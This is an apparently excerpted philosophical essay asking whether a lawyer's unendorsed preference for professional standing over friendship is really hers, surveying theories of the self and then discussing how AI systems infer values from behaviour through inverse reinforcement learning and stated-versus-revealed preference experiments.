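A cynic will say that this makes good values too easy to have, since anyone could keep an admirable set by apologising often enough. Bilgrami's requirement that the person try to do better is meant to prevent this, but it's hard to apply to the lawyer's last two years. She cancelled the dinners one at a time and didn't notice the pattern, so she could hardly have tried to correct it. That excuse no longer holds now that she has read the summary.

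She also seems to have more than a mere disposition like the tendency to sneeze in bright light. When an invitation arrives, it strikes her as important, and she may give reasons for accepting it. On Scheffler's account, these responses are part of valuing, though not all of it. Whether such a partial value belongs to her depends on what one thinks a self is.

Bilgrami does give her friends a way to find out what she is committed to. One of them can tell her that she always does this. If she admits it and moves the client to another night, she is probably committed to what she says about friendship. If she replies that he doesn't understand how the profession works, the assistant may have been right about her commitment as well.

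## Which theories of the self would count an unendorsed value as one's own?

The lawyer's friends may worry more about whether this ranking of standing above friendship is really hers than about what she is committed to. She could honestly answer both yes and no, because "really hers" has at least three meanings.

The ranking could be hers because it is part of her psychology, just as a tune stuck in her head is hers and not her neighbour's. It could be hers because she has to answer for it, so a friend can fairly ask her to justify it or apologise. Or it could be hers because it is her own position, so anyone who knew about it would know which side she takes.

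Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, gives examples that separate these meanings. A neuroscientist stimulates a man's brain so that he briefly hates certain people and wants them harmed. The hatred occurs in his own mind, but Scanlon thinks it has no moral significance, because anyone would react in the same way and it reveals nothing about what he is like. In another example, a teacher can't stand the thought of how pleased a rival would be if the rival's daughter got a leading role in the school play. The teacher judges that this is no reason to deny the girl the part, but it keeps seeming like one to him. Scanlon holds that such attitudes bear on what we should think of a person even if he rejects and controls them, so the teacher has to answer for his spite although he doesn't endorse it.

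In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) goes further and denies that there is a single thing called the self. What a person blames when she blames herself need not be what governs her when she governs herself. If so, a theory could be right about one kind of ownership and wrong about another.

### Siding with one desire against another

Harry Frankfurt's theory, like Lewis's, relies on second-order desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) says that someone has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. His unwilling addict wants to take a drug, also wants to refrain, and wants the second desire to win, but it never does. Frankfurt grants that both desires belong to the man, but says that by siding with the desire to refrain, he makes it "more truly his own" and withdraws from the desire to take the drug.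 The addict can then say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own.

In a later essay, *Identification and Externality*, Frankfurt compares some passions to a spasm in a man's leg. Like every movement of his body, the spasm is his in one sense, but it is not something he does. In a passage that Scanlon quotes, Frankfurt calls it only a "gross literal truth" that everything in a person's mind belongs to that person.

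On this test, the lawyer's ranking isn't her own. When a client rings on the night of a friend's dinner, she wants to be moved by her affection for the friend. She doesn't struggle as the addict does, but Frankfurt doesn't require a struggle. He says some people are moved by nastiness when they mean to be kind, without thinking about it beforehand or resisting it.

The verdict is less simple for the two years before she read the summary. She had no view then about which desire should win, because she hadn't noticed that they were competing. Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton, and he allows that adults sometimes act wantonly. The lawyer may have been a wanton about her Thursday evenings. If so, she hadn't withdrawn herself from the ranking, and it became foreign to her only when she read about it and objected. This makes sense if owning a desire is something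 a person does, rather than a fact the assistant could find in her calendar.

In later work, as Scanlon explains, Frankfurt distinguished two kinds of conflict between desires. In one, two desires compete for priority, and the one ranked lower is still fully the person's own. In the other, deeper kind, the person expels one desire altogether, as an "outlaw". The addict wants his craving gone, but the lawyer only wants her ambition to take second place. So on Frankfurt's later account, her desire for standing is fully her own, but the precedence it takes over her friends is not.

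In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asks why second-order desires should have any special authority. They are still desires, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. A person could be a wanton about her second-order desires too, and not care which of them won. If she needs a third-order desire to settle the matter, the same question arises about that one. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and replied that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask, but Watson thinks Frankfurt is just forbidding the question.

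*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) recounts that Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of a decisive commitment was obscure. He then described the commitment as a decision that a person makes for a reason. This is a better reply, since the lawyer sides with her friends because of what she thinks they are worth, not arbitrarily. But then her judgement about her friends explains her commitment, and her desire about her desires seems to follow from that judgement, which is roughly what Watson had claimed.

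Velleman raises a different worry, that disowning a desire may be a way of avoiding it. His example is Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and violently hated his father. While describing his thoughts of harm coming to his father, the Rat Man broke off to assure Freud that they were "entirely foreign and repugnant to him". Freud traced his illness to the repression of this hatred. Velleman concludes that the man suffered less from his mixed feelings than from disowning his hatred, which is something like Frankfurt's cure for such conflict.

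When people reject a desire, Frankfurt wants them to do so openly rather than repress it. Velleman answers that open rejection would hardly have made the Rat Man healthier, and that he needed to accept his hostility as part of himself and let it mix with his love. This should worry the lawyer a little, because she disowned the ranking before she had finished reading about it. She might do better to admit how much she enjoys being important, which she could do without thinking that the enjoyment is worth a friend's wedding. Velleman's point therefore doesn't show that the ranking is her own, though it does show that "this isn't me" can be a poor way to deal with something that is plainly in her.

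### What a person would say in a cool moment

Watson divides the mind by sources of motivation rather than by orders of desire. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of whatever moves her to act. The two overlap a great deal, but a person can be moved to do something other than what she judges she should do.

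Sometimes a person wants a thing without valuing it at all. For example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but sees nothing good in doing so. More often, a person values what she wants but wants it more strongly than she values it, as the lawyer does.

Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would set out, in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. The lawyer had such a moment with the summary in front of her, and she put her friends first. On this view, her regard for standing is one of her values, but its priority over friendship belongs only to her motivational system.

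He doesn't think people hold every value they claim to hold. If a supposed value never inclined someone to act when it should, that would be evidence that she didn't hold it. The lawyer did make it to a few dinners, so her regard for her friends has some influence on what she does. She could still be deceiving herself about how much they matter to her, and she can't rule this out by calmly asking herself again.

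Watson also considers attitudes that people have merely absorbed. A man brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may feel guilty about leaving his wife, although he no longer sees any justification for staying. Watson says that the man's aversion to divorce isn't one of his values. The lawyer could say the same of a craving for status that she picked up from her first employer.

But her "no" may also be something she absorbed. Children learn early that they are supposed to say friends matter more than success. Watson can answer that an attitude's origin doesn't disqualify it. The man's aversion to divorce persists without the support of his judgement, so it isn't a value, whereas the lawyer still judges, when she thinks about her friends, that they are worth more. This answer lets her considered judgement settle what she values, but it does the same for people whose considered judgements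 are terrible.

### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck learned in Sunday school that people who do what he is doing go to hell, and he thinks of Jim as somebody else's property. Oxford University Press' *Being true to your true self* (2015) retells the moment when he has to decide whether to turn Jim in. At first he leans towards doing so. Then he remembers Jim's company and kindness on the river, and with trembling hands he decides to go to hell instead.

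If Huck's values are those he would state when calm, he sides with the slaveholders, and his kindness to Jim is a lapse. Yet most readers think his kindness is the best thing about him. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call such cases inverse akrasia, because the person acts against his judgement but does the right thing. They object to theories that identify a "Real Self" with reflective reason or higher-order volitions, because these theories can't explain why Huck deserves praise.

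In "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self," Arpaly and Schroeder propose that praise and blame depend on how well the motives behind an action are integrated into the person's whole personality. A motive is well integrated if it shapes much of what the person does and feels and doesn't clash with other motives that run equally deep. Huck's sympathy for Jim counts whether or not he approves of it, because it has shaped how he has treated Jim for weeks, while the Sunday-school lesson has done little except make him miserable.

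The lawyer's preference for standing does well on this test. It fills her evenings, she can lose a week's sleep over it, and it affects whom she notices in a room. A kleptomaniac's urge to steal, by contrast, might arrive at random and have nothing to do with anything else he cares about. But her preference clashes with her affection for her friends and with her considered judgement, which are also parts of the whole. So the ranking is largely her own, though less so than if she had no regrets, and an answer in degrees seems to suit her better than a yes or a no.

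Huck might reject the praise by saying that he doesn't want to be nice to Jim and just can't help it. The Metapsychology review of Arpaly's later book, *Unprincipled Virtue*, raises this objection. People don't usually deserve credit for what they can't help. Arpaly can reply that Huck, unlike someone with a twitch, acts for excellent reasons. He helps Jim because he sees him as a friend and a fellow human being, whether or not he would list these as his reasons. The lawyer might likewise say that she couldn't help accepting the client's invitation, but she accepted because of the interesting work and the judges who listen to her, both of which she finds good.

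Twain's Huck may not fit the philosophers' description of him. Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel, especially of its ending, doesn't support the lessons that Arpaly and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett draw from it. In the last chapters, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's absurdly elaborate plan to free Jim, which keeps Jim locked up much longer than necessary. A boy whose respect for Jim ran all through his personality might have objected more. But the philosophical argument only requires that a boy with deep sympathy and bad principles be possible, and there have surely been some such boys.

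### Caring without endorsing

In *Caring and Internality* (2007), Agnieszka Jaworska drops Frankfurt's requirement that a person reflect on an attitude for it to belong to them in the strict sense. She argues that caring about something is enough. Young children can't step back and assess their desires, but they can care deeply about a parent or sibling, and it would be strange to treat this caring as something that merely happens in them.

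Jaworska describes caring as a coherent pattern of emotions and desires directed at one object. Someone who cares about her sister is glad when the sister does well, afraid when she is in danger, relieved when the danger passes and stricken if she dies. Jaworska argues that such patterns belong to the person because, unlike a passing urge, they connect her feelings and conduct over time and so help to unify her life.

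The lawyer plainly has such a pattern of feelings about her standing, and another about her friends. If she cares more about standing, then the greater care is as much hers as the lesser one, and her refusal to endorse it makes no difference. (Unlike Scheffler's account of valuing, Jaworska's account of caring doesn't require her to believe the thing worthwhile.)

Chandra Sripada has developed a similar view, which Rudy-Hiller describes in detail in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*. For Sripada, a person who cares about something wants things for its sake, is committed to keeping that motivation alive if it begins to fade, tends to judge the thing favourably, and has emotions that depend on how it fares. The lawyer meets most of this description, but she isn't committed to keeping her ambition ahead of her friendships, and would let it fade if it began to. Sripada also thinks of the self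 as a mosaic whose pieces can conflict, so she can care about her standing and still care about her friends.

Perhaps not every care represents the point of view of the person who has it. Suppose a woman has left a man who treated her badly, but she still worries when he is ill and is pleased when she hears of his successes. She wishes she could stop. Jaworska could answer that her care differs greatly from an addict's craving, because she would grieve if the man died, whereas the addict would be glad to lose his craving. So when she fights the care, she is fighting a part of herself. This seems right, but it establishes only that the care is deeply hers. If a friend asked her whether the man deserved it, she would have to say no, and her answer would express a point of view opposed to the care.

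Rudy-Hiller raises a different objection with a reversed version of the Huck case, in which Huck has the same sympathies but overcomes them, follows his principles and hands Jim over. He would deserve blame. Yet on a view like Sripada's, the act wouldn't express his real self, because it goes against what he cares about. In another of Rudy-Hiller's examples, a young admirer of Ayn Rand is generous by nature but believes in selfishness. One day she summons the willpower to act on her belief and scornfully refuses to help a charity. She also seems to deserve blame, even though the act is quite out of character.

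A defender of the view might say that these people must care a little about something on the other side, such as property rights or not being a conformist. Rudy-Hiller replies that one could say this about nearly any action, since even the unwilling addict cares about pleasure. And people can follow a rule without caring about it, like someone who has kept a kosher diet since childhood and realises one day that the rules mean nothing to her.

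Rudy-Hiller concludes that philosophers should stop talking about real selves when they discuss responsibility. This goes a little far, because the lawyer's friends want to know what she is like as well as whether to be annoyed with her. But the conclusion does give us a good reason not to make her answerability depend on first identifying her deepest self.

### Answering for what one rejects

Angela Smith's theory is mainly about answerability. In *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment*, Smith (2006) counts herself among a growing number of philosophers who deny that people must have chosen or controlled something to be responsible for it. They ask instead whether it expresses the person's judgements, values or commitments.

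Smith had set out her own version in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), which begins with her forgetting a close friend's birthday. She hadn't decided to forget it, but she was mortified and apologised. Smith thinks her reaction makes sense because what slips a person's mind can reflect what she takes to be important. On her view, an attitude is a person's own, in the sense that matters for criticism, if it is rationally connected to her evaluative judgements. Those judgements needn't be conscious, and can be standing tendencies to see some things as mattering and others as not.

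The lawyer's ranking is hers on this test. On eleven occasions when a client rang, dinner with a friend didn't strike her as much of an obstacle. A friend can reasonably ask her what she was thinking. She can't escape the question by saying that she never decided to put him second, because his complaint is more or less that she did it without having to decide.

Scanlon, who holds a similar view, imagines a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but to whom they never occur spontaneously. When he makes plans with other people, he has to remind himself to consider what she would want, and he always does. Scanlon thinks she might appreciate this and still reasonably wish it weren't necessary. It may be enough for strangers to check their first reactions to each other, but friends and spouses want some of those reactions to be right to begin with. The lawyer could set up similar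 reminders, and her friends would see more of her, but they might still mind a little if they found out.

Smith holds that the lawyer's ranking expresses a judgement, but it is unclear which one. The ranking seems to conflict with her judgement that her friends are worth more. Smith has to say that she also makes the opposite judgement without being aware of it, and the evidence for that judgement is largely the conduct it is meant to explain. If every stubborn attitude came with a hidden judgement, nobody could have an attitude that conflicted with all their judgements.

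Scanlon offers a way around this problem. He holds that some kinds of attitude should respond to a person's judgement, and would if she were fully rational. Treating a client's invitation as more important than a friend's dinner is one such attitude, unlike a headache. So the lawyer can be answerable for the ranking even if no hidden judgement lies behind it, because it consists in taking some things as reasons, which her judgement ought to govern. He also thinks the origin of such an attitude makes no difference. If the neuroscientist had permanently changed the man so that he was angry whenever certain people prospered, the man would have become a worse person, even if he thought the anger disreputable.

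Levy argues in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that, on this kind of view, control matters only when its absence shows that an action doesn't reflect where the person stands on questions of value. That seems harsh on someone whom a neuroscientist has tampered with, and Scanlon's verdict on the man is easier to accept as a description of what he is now like than as a reason to resent him. The lawyer can't appeal to anything so dramatic, because her busy profession encouraged her but didn't tamper with her brain.

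David Shoemaker argues that people's moral practices contain three separate conceptions of responsibility, which concern whether something is attributable to a person, whether she is answerable for it, and whether others may hold her to account for it. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends a single conception against him. Shoemaker's division looks useful for attitudes like the lawyer's. If her friend asks her to justify the ranking, she can't, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for her to be answerable for it.

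Smith can say that it is fair to ask for a justification even when there isn't one. The lawyer would then owe her friend an acknowledgement that she was wrong, and probably some amends. This is a good reply, and it shows that answering for an attitude has little to do with being able to defend it. If the lawyer could have defended the ranking, she would have thought she had less to apologise for. Responsibility in Smith's sense also goes beyond Moran's external responsibility, since the lawyer owes her friend an answer whether or not she has started managing the attitude from outside.

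### What observers count as the true self

Most people who hear about the lawyer will think her friends should come first, and this could influence which value they think is really hers.

The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested this kind of influence in three studies, published as *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In the first, participants read about people's behaviour and judged how far it reflected those people's true selves. They were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad. The second study repeated this finding and showed that the judgments depended on the observer's own values, so liberals and conservatives could see different true selves in the same person.

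In the third study, the researchers varied whether a belief or a feeling motivated the behaviour. Participants still tended to count whatever they approved of as part of the man's true self, whether it was a belief or a feeling. They did not consistently identify the true self with his convictions, as Watson does, or with his gut feelings.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found the same tendency among people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among Americans with a low opinion of humanity (*Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, 2018).

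David Faraci and Shoemaker compare Huck with JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo is the son of a brutal dictator, grows up admiring his father and becomes just as cruel. Both JoJo and Huck have learned a bad morality. *Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker 2014) examines whether such ignorance affects praise and blame equally, and it seems not to. Shoemaker explains on Oxford University Press's blog that people think JoJo's moral ignorance makes him slightly less blameworthy, but don't think Huck's makes him any less praiseworthy. In some of their studies, people thought it made Huck more praiseworthy.

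A belief in good true selves would explain the difference. People could think that JoJo's cruelty comes from his upbringing while Huck's kindness comes from Huck. Alternatively, people may be less willing to credit an action to someone when they can see what else produced it. JoJo's childhood offers an obvious outside cause for his cruelty, whereas nothing in Huck's childhood explains his kindness to Jim. The two explanations predict different judgments about a cruel person from a kind home.

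These findings should make philosophers more careful with Huck. Because readers approve of what he does, they may be inclined to think it expresses his true self, whatever the structure of his mind. A fairer test would also include a boy with the opposite conflict, who sincerely believes that slavery is wrong but has a steady, deep-rooted desire to collect the reward for Jim. If integration makes a motive one's own, this boy's greed could belong to him as fully as Huck's sympathy belongs to Huck. Arpaly and Schroeder can accept this, but many people would probably prefer to say that the greed wasn't part of the boy's true self.

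The same check works for the lawyer. Suppose a second lawyer reads that she values her friends above her standing. She kept every dinner with friends and cancelled on clients, but she sincerely thinks her career is worth more, and she is annoyed with herself. Her case has the same structure as the first lawyer's. Anyone who tells her that she has a warm heart and should stop fighting it, but tells the first lawyer that she is better than her calendar suggests, is probably relying on a view about friendship to decide which values are really theirs.

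So when a friend tells the first lawyer "That isn't really you", he may mostly be telling her what he values. He could still be right, since the experiments are about how observers decide, not what makes a value someone's own. But each theory has to treat the two lawyers alike. The first lawyer accepts her wish for standing but rejects her ranking of it above her friends, and the table applies the theories only to that ranking.

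| Theory | Is the ranking her own? | Part of her psychology | Something she answers for | Something that speaks for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: identification | No, because she sides against it. | Yes | Probably, since no irresistible craving made her cancel. | No |
| Watson: valuational system | No, because in a cool moment she puts her friends first. | Yes | Probably, unless the drive is compulsive. | No |
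| Arpaly and Schroeder: whole self | Largely, because it runs deep but clashes with her affections and judgement. | Yes | Yes, in proportion to how well it is integrated. | Only in part, since her judgement also belongs to the whole. |
| Jaworska: caring | Yes, if she cares more about standing. | Yes | The test leaves this open. | Yes on Jaworska's view, though her care for her friends does too. |
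| Smith: evaluative judgement | Yes, because it shows in what she treats as important. | Yes | Yes | No, since she can only answer for it by criticising it. |

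## Can behaviour show what a person values, as opposed to what she does?

The lawyer must actually rank standing above friendship before theories of the self can disagree about whether that ranking is really hers. The assistant inferred the ranking from eleven cancelled dinners, a flight she didn't buy and much other evidence, but it could be wrong about her reasons even if it is right about everything she did.

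### How software gets from choices to goals

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation, and finds by trial and error how to score well. This function is easy to write for chess, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but nobody knows how to write one for a good evening. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from recorded behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys these methods alongside very similar ones that economists developed separately to estimate revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from what people choose rather than from what they say.

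For the lawyer, a program might start with a few features of an evening, such as whether a client is there, whether a friend is there and how much sleep she gets afterwards. It gives each feature a weight, predicts how a person with those weights would spend two years of evenings, and compares the prediction with her calendar. If the prediction has her seeing friends more often than she did, the program lowers the weight on friends and tries again. It stops when the predicted evenings match the real ones on average.

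The program also needs a rule for how weights lead to behaviour. Nobody picks the best option every time, so a common rule is that the odds of choosing one option over another grow exponentially with the difference in their scores. If a client and a friend want the same evening and the lawyer picks the client nine times out of ten, the client's score is about 2.2 points higher than the friend's, because 2.2 is roughly the natural logarithm of nine, the odds of picking the client.

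This works well when a good prediction is enough. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A driver who avoids a hill might dislike steep roads or distrust his old car's brakes. Google Maps can send him round the hill in either case, but if the brakes are the reason, that route may no longer suit him once he buys a new car.

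An assistant built on a language model can skip the table of weights. It reads the record and writes a description, using what it learned from human writing about why people do things. ChatGPT already keeps notes of this kind. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. The study found that the AI had initiated most of the entries and that they often contained psychological or personal information. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, describes an upgrade that lets ChatGPT synthesise what it knows about a user and revise it over time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026, some paying users can also have it respond whenever a Gmail or Slack message arrives, so it can work with much the same records as the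 lawyer's assistant.

A memory that a user often works late records a pattern in her behaviour. Saying that she values her standing above her friends goes further, because it explains the pattern. Behavior Latticing, the research system that inferred Amy's wish to look serious, offers explanations of this kind.

### Different goals behind the same acts

Behaviour results from a goal and a way of pursuing it, and an observer sees neither. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give an example that fits the lawyer. Putting a career ahead of relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. They also point out that revealed preferences mix values with addictions, impulses and passing fads. Economists have tried to separate these, for instance by leaving out choices that people make while addicted. But the choices don't show which conditions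 should disqualify a choice, so somebody has to decide.

Researchers call this the identification problem, and it arises even for a perfectly rational person. Suppose r is the lawyer's true reward function. Pick any number h for each situation she could be in, and let β, a number slightly below one, express how much less she cares about a reward that comes one step later. Then the function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

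leads to exactly the same behaviour as r. Here s is her present situation, a is what she does, s′ is the situation she ends up in, and E takes the average over the situations that might follow. It's as if someone paid her a bonus on entering each situation and took it back when she left. The bonuses cancel out over time, so they give her no reason to act differently, and no record of her conduct could show whether she receives them.

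They begin to matter when the consequences of her acts change, because bonuses calculated for the old circumstances no longer cancel. An assistant could account perfectly for two years of her behaviour at the office and still be badly wrong about what she would do on a sabbatical.

However, the sabbatical would also help the assistant. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer who sees someone in two sufficiently different environments can recover that person's reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect her choices. But the proof assumes that the observer already knows how the person turns her goals into actions, and nobody knows this about real people.

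### Why the simplest explanation may be a silly one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call whatever leads from a person's goals to her behaviour a planner. It includes all her rationality and all her biases, and the observer has to infer it along with the reward function. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The lawyer's calendar is therefore compatible with her valuing standing, friendship or anything else, if she has the biases that would lead from that value to her behaviour.

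Some of the explanations that fit her calendar are plainly absurd:

- She has no goals, and just does the things in the calendar.
- At each moment she wants to do precisely what she then does, and she always succeeds.
- At each moment she wants to avoid what she then does, and she always fails.

A scientist would normally deal with this by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and find that preferring the simplest doesn't help. Any explanation of the calendar has to imply the calendar, so it can't be much shorter than the calendar. The absurd explanations are hardly longer than that, since each is just the calendar and a line or two of code. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to include how far she underestimates the length of a meeting,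 how tiredness affects her and much else. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language, but only argue informally that realistic ones are more complex.

They also show that an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a realistic explanation of a person's behaviour from one in which she has the opposite goals and pursues them in the opposite way. Unlike the problem of the cancelling bonuses, this one may remain even if the observer watches her in more environments.

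Nobody thinks that the lawyer wants nothing or fails at everything, but people rule these explanations out by relying on what they already assume about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone. A milder version of the mirror image should also be taken seriously, because the lawyer herself would say roughly that she values her friends more and is bad at acting on it.

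The theorem also applies to what she says she values, because speaking is behaviour too. Her avowal is one piece of evidence among others, and to interpret it the assistant needs a further assumption about whether she is sincere and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Judgements about other people's motives also vary between cultures, so an explanation of the lawyer's conduct partly depends on who gives it. This presumably holds for an assistant that learned about motives from other people's writing.

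They see no reason for despair, and hope that a few modest assumptions and enough data might solve the problem. Later work has made this look harder. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong an observer's model of behaviour can be before the inferred goals are wrong too. For the three most common models, even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts the future can lead the observer to infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. If the lawyer cares a great deal about the distant future, for example, she may be cancelling dinners now to make partner sooner and have her evenings free for friends at fifty. If she cares mostly about this month, the same cancellations suggest that she prefers clients to friends.

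These results concern the worst case, and the errors may be smaller in ordinary cases. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the model improved. They conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check what it infers, which seems about right.

Some researchers infer one unknown by fixing the other. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a method that recovers what simulated drivers pay attention to, taking their goals as given. The lawyer's assistant can't take her goals as given, because it is trying to find them.

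More evidence of the same kind may add nothing. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users who repeatedly choose among options that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Suppose four in ten client events are worth attending, but the lawyer remembers half of the dull ones as good. She will think seven in ten are good, because she counts the four good ones and three of the six dull ones. A colleague with an accurate memory, at a firm where seven in ten events really are good, would show exactly the same pattern of choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody who sees only the choices can tell two such people apart, however long they watch. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, their best classifiers were right 50% of the time.

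### An offer that separates ambition from fear

Suppose the assistant gives even odds to two explanations of the lawyer's late nights at the office. Either she values standing, or she fears the senior partners' disapproval. Both explanations give a 0.9 chance that she will stay late on any given night, so the odds stay even however many late nights the assistant observes.

Then a senior partner offers her a way to leave on time on Thursdays. A colleague will cover for her, and the partner makes it clear that nobody will think less of her. If she has been staying out of fear, most of her reason for staying has gone, so suppose the chance that she accepts is 0.6. If she has been staying for the sake of her standing, the important work still happens on Thursday night and somebody else will get the credit, so suppose the chance is only 0.2.

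She accepts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she values standing is now

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

| What the assistant has seen | Probability that she values standing | Probability that she fears disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Forty late nights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Forty late nights, then she accepts the offer | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Forty late nights, then she declines the offer | 0.67 | 0.33 |

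The assistant learns more from one Thursday than from forty late nights, because on those nights ambition and fear both gave the lawyer reason to stay. The offer removes what a frightened person would hope to gain by staying but keeps what an ambitious person would hope to gain. Edelman and colleagues are therefore right that ambition and pressure look identical in the lawyer's calendar, but her response to other requests could differ depending on which one motivates her.

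The result is only as reliable as the 0.2 and the 0.6, which come from assumptions about how ambitious and frightened people behave. If she suspects the partner is testing her loyalty, fear would make her decline. An ambitious lawyer might accept because she was exhausted that week. There may also be a third explanation, such as a dislike of going home to an empty flat. The assistant divided all its confidence between two explanations, so it will treat evidence against one as evidence for the other, even if both are wrong.

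Biechy and colleagues found something similar for confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results from an option they already believe in. In their model, an observer can detect this bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly. A biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing the option after an unbiased user would have given up on it. In simulations, sixteen failures in a row distinguished the two kinds of user well enough. The test reveals nothing about a bias that doesn't depend on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues also say that sixteen forced failures would disrupt real users far too much, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. The partner's offer is better in this respect, because it is genuine and the lawyer can turn it down.

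Even a very good test of this kind would not show whether she endorses what moves her. Suppose further offers make the assistant 99% sure that the lawyer fears disapproval. The lawyer may think her fear is childish. A colleague with the same fear would also take the free Thursday, but she may think that a professional ought to care what her seniors think of her.

If the firm instead offered to pay for a course that reduces anxiety about other people's opinions, the lawyer would probably be more likely to sign up than her colleague. So behaviour can be evidence of what a person endorses as well as of what drives her, and an assistant might learn quite reliably that the lawyer rejects her fear. But the assistant couldn't decide for her whether the partners' good opinion was worth so many of her evenings.

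### Is it better to tell an assistant or to show it?

Letting people say what they want might avoid the ambiguity of inferring it from their behaviour. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches in an experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each participant first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Later they made 13 more similar choices. Their earnings could depend on how well an agent had chosen for them, so they had a reason to write carefully.

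Ellis and Huang gave one agent the participant's first 13 choices and another the written instructions. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had to predict the 13 later choices. The agent with the choices got 74% right and the agent with the instructions got 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the participant got 65%, because some lotteries are obviously better than others.

The difference is statistically significant but small, at less than half a question in thirteen. The more impressive result is that two well-chosen lottery choices were enough to match a participant's written instructions. The trouble seems to have been that people find it hard to put the relevant information into words. Written instructions can evidently convey it, because an agent got 73% right when it followed instructions that Claude had written from a participant's first 13 choices.

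People also did not know which approach suited them. The choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When one of the two agents was better and participants had to pick one to act for them, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably different from chance.

"Better" in this experiment means better at predicting the same person's later choices. Ellis and Huang didn't tell participants that their later choices would be used this way, so nobody had a reason to choose in line with their own instructions just to make the agent look accurate. That was sensible, and for lotteries the standard seems mostly fair. But by the same standard, an assistant would serve the lawyer well if it correctly predicted that she would cancel on her friends again next Thursday, and her own instruction to put friends first would count as a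 bad description of her.

The problem already shows up faintly in the lotteries. Some of them tested for a well-known inconsistency, in which a person prefers a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but also prefers a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair just divides the chances in the first by four, so on the standard theory of rational choice her preference shouldn't change. The choices had their biggest advantage over the instructions among participants who showed inconsistencies like this most often. Yet Armstrong and Mindermann mention an older study of a closely related puzzle, in which some people changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument, so an agent that learns from choices will repeat a pattern that its user might want to correct.

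Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases in which stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because people give in to immediate rewards or say what sounds respectable. They note that it may then be unclear what a person's true preferences are. Companies may already be handling such conflicts differently. When an agent had information about both stated and revealed preferences, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

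### What people react to and what they say they want

Social media companies have relied on revealed preferences for years, but stated preferences look like a better guide to what their users value. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. The site ranked posts by how likely each user was to reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

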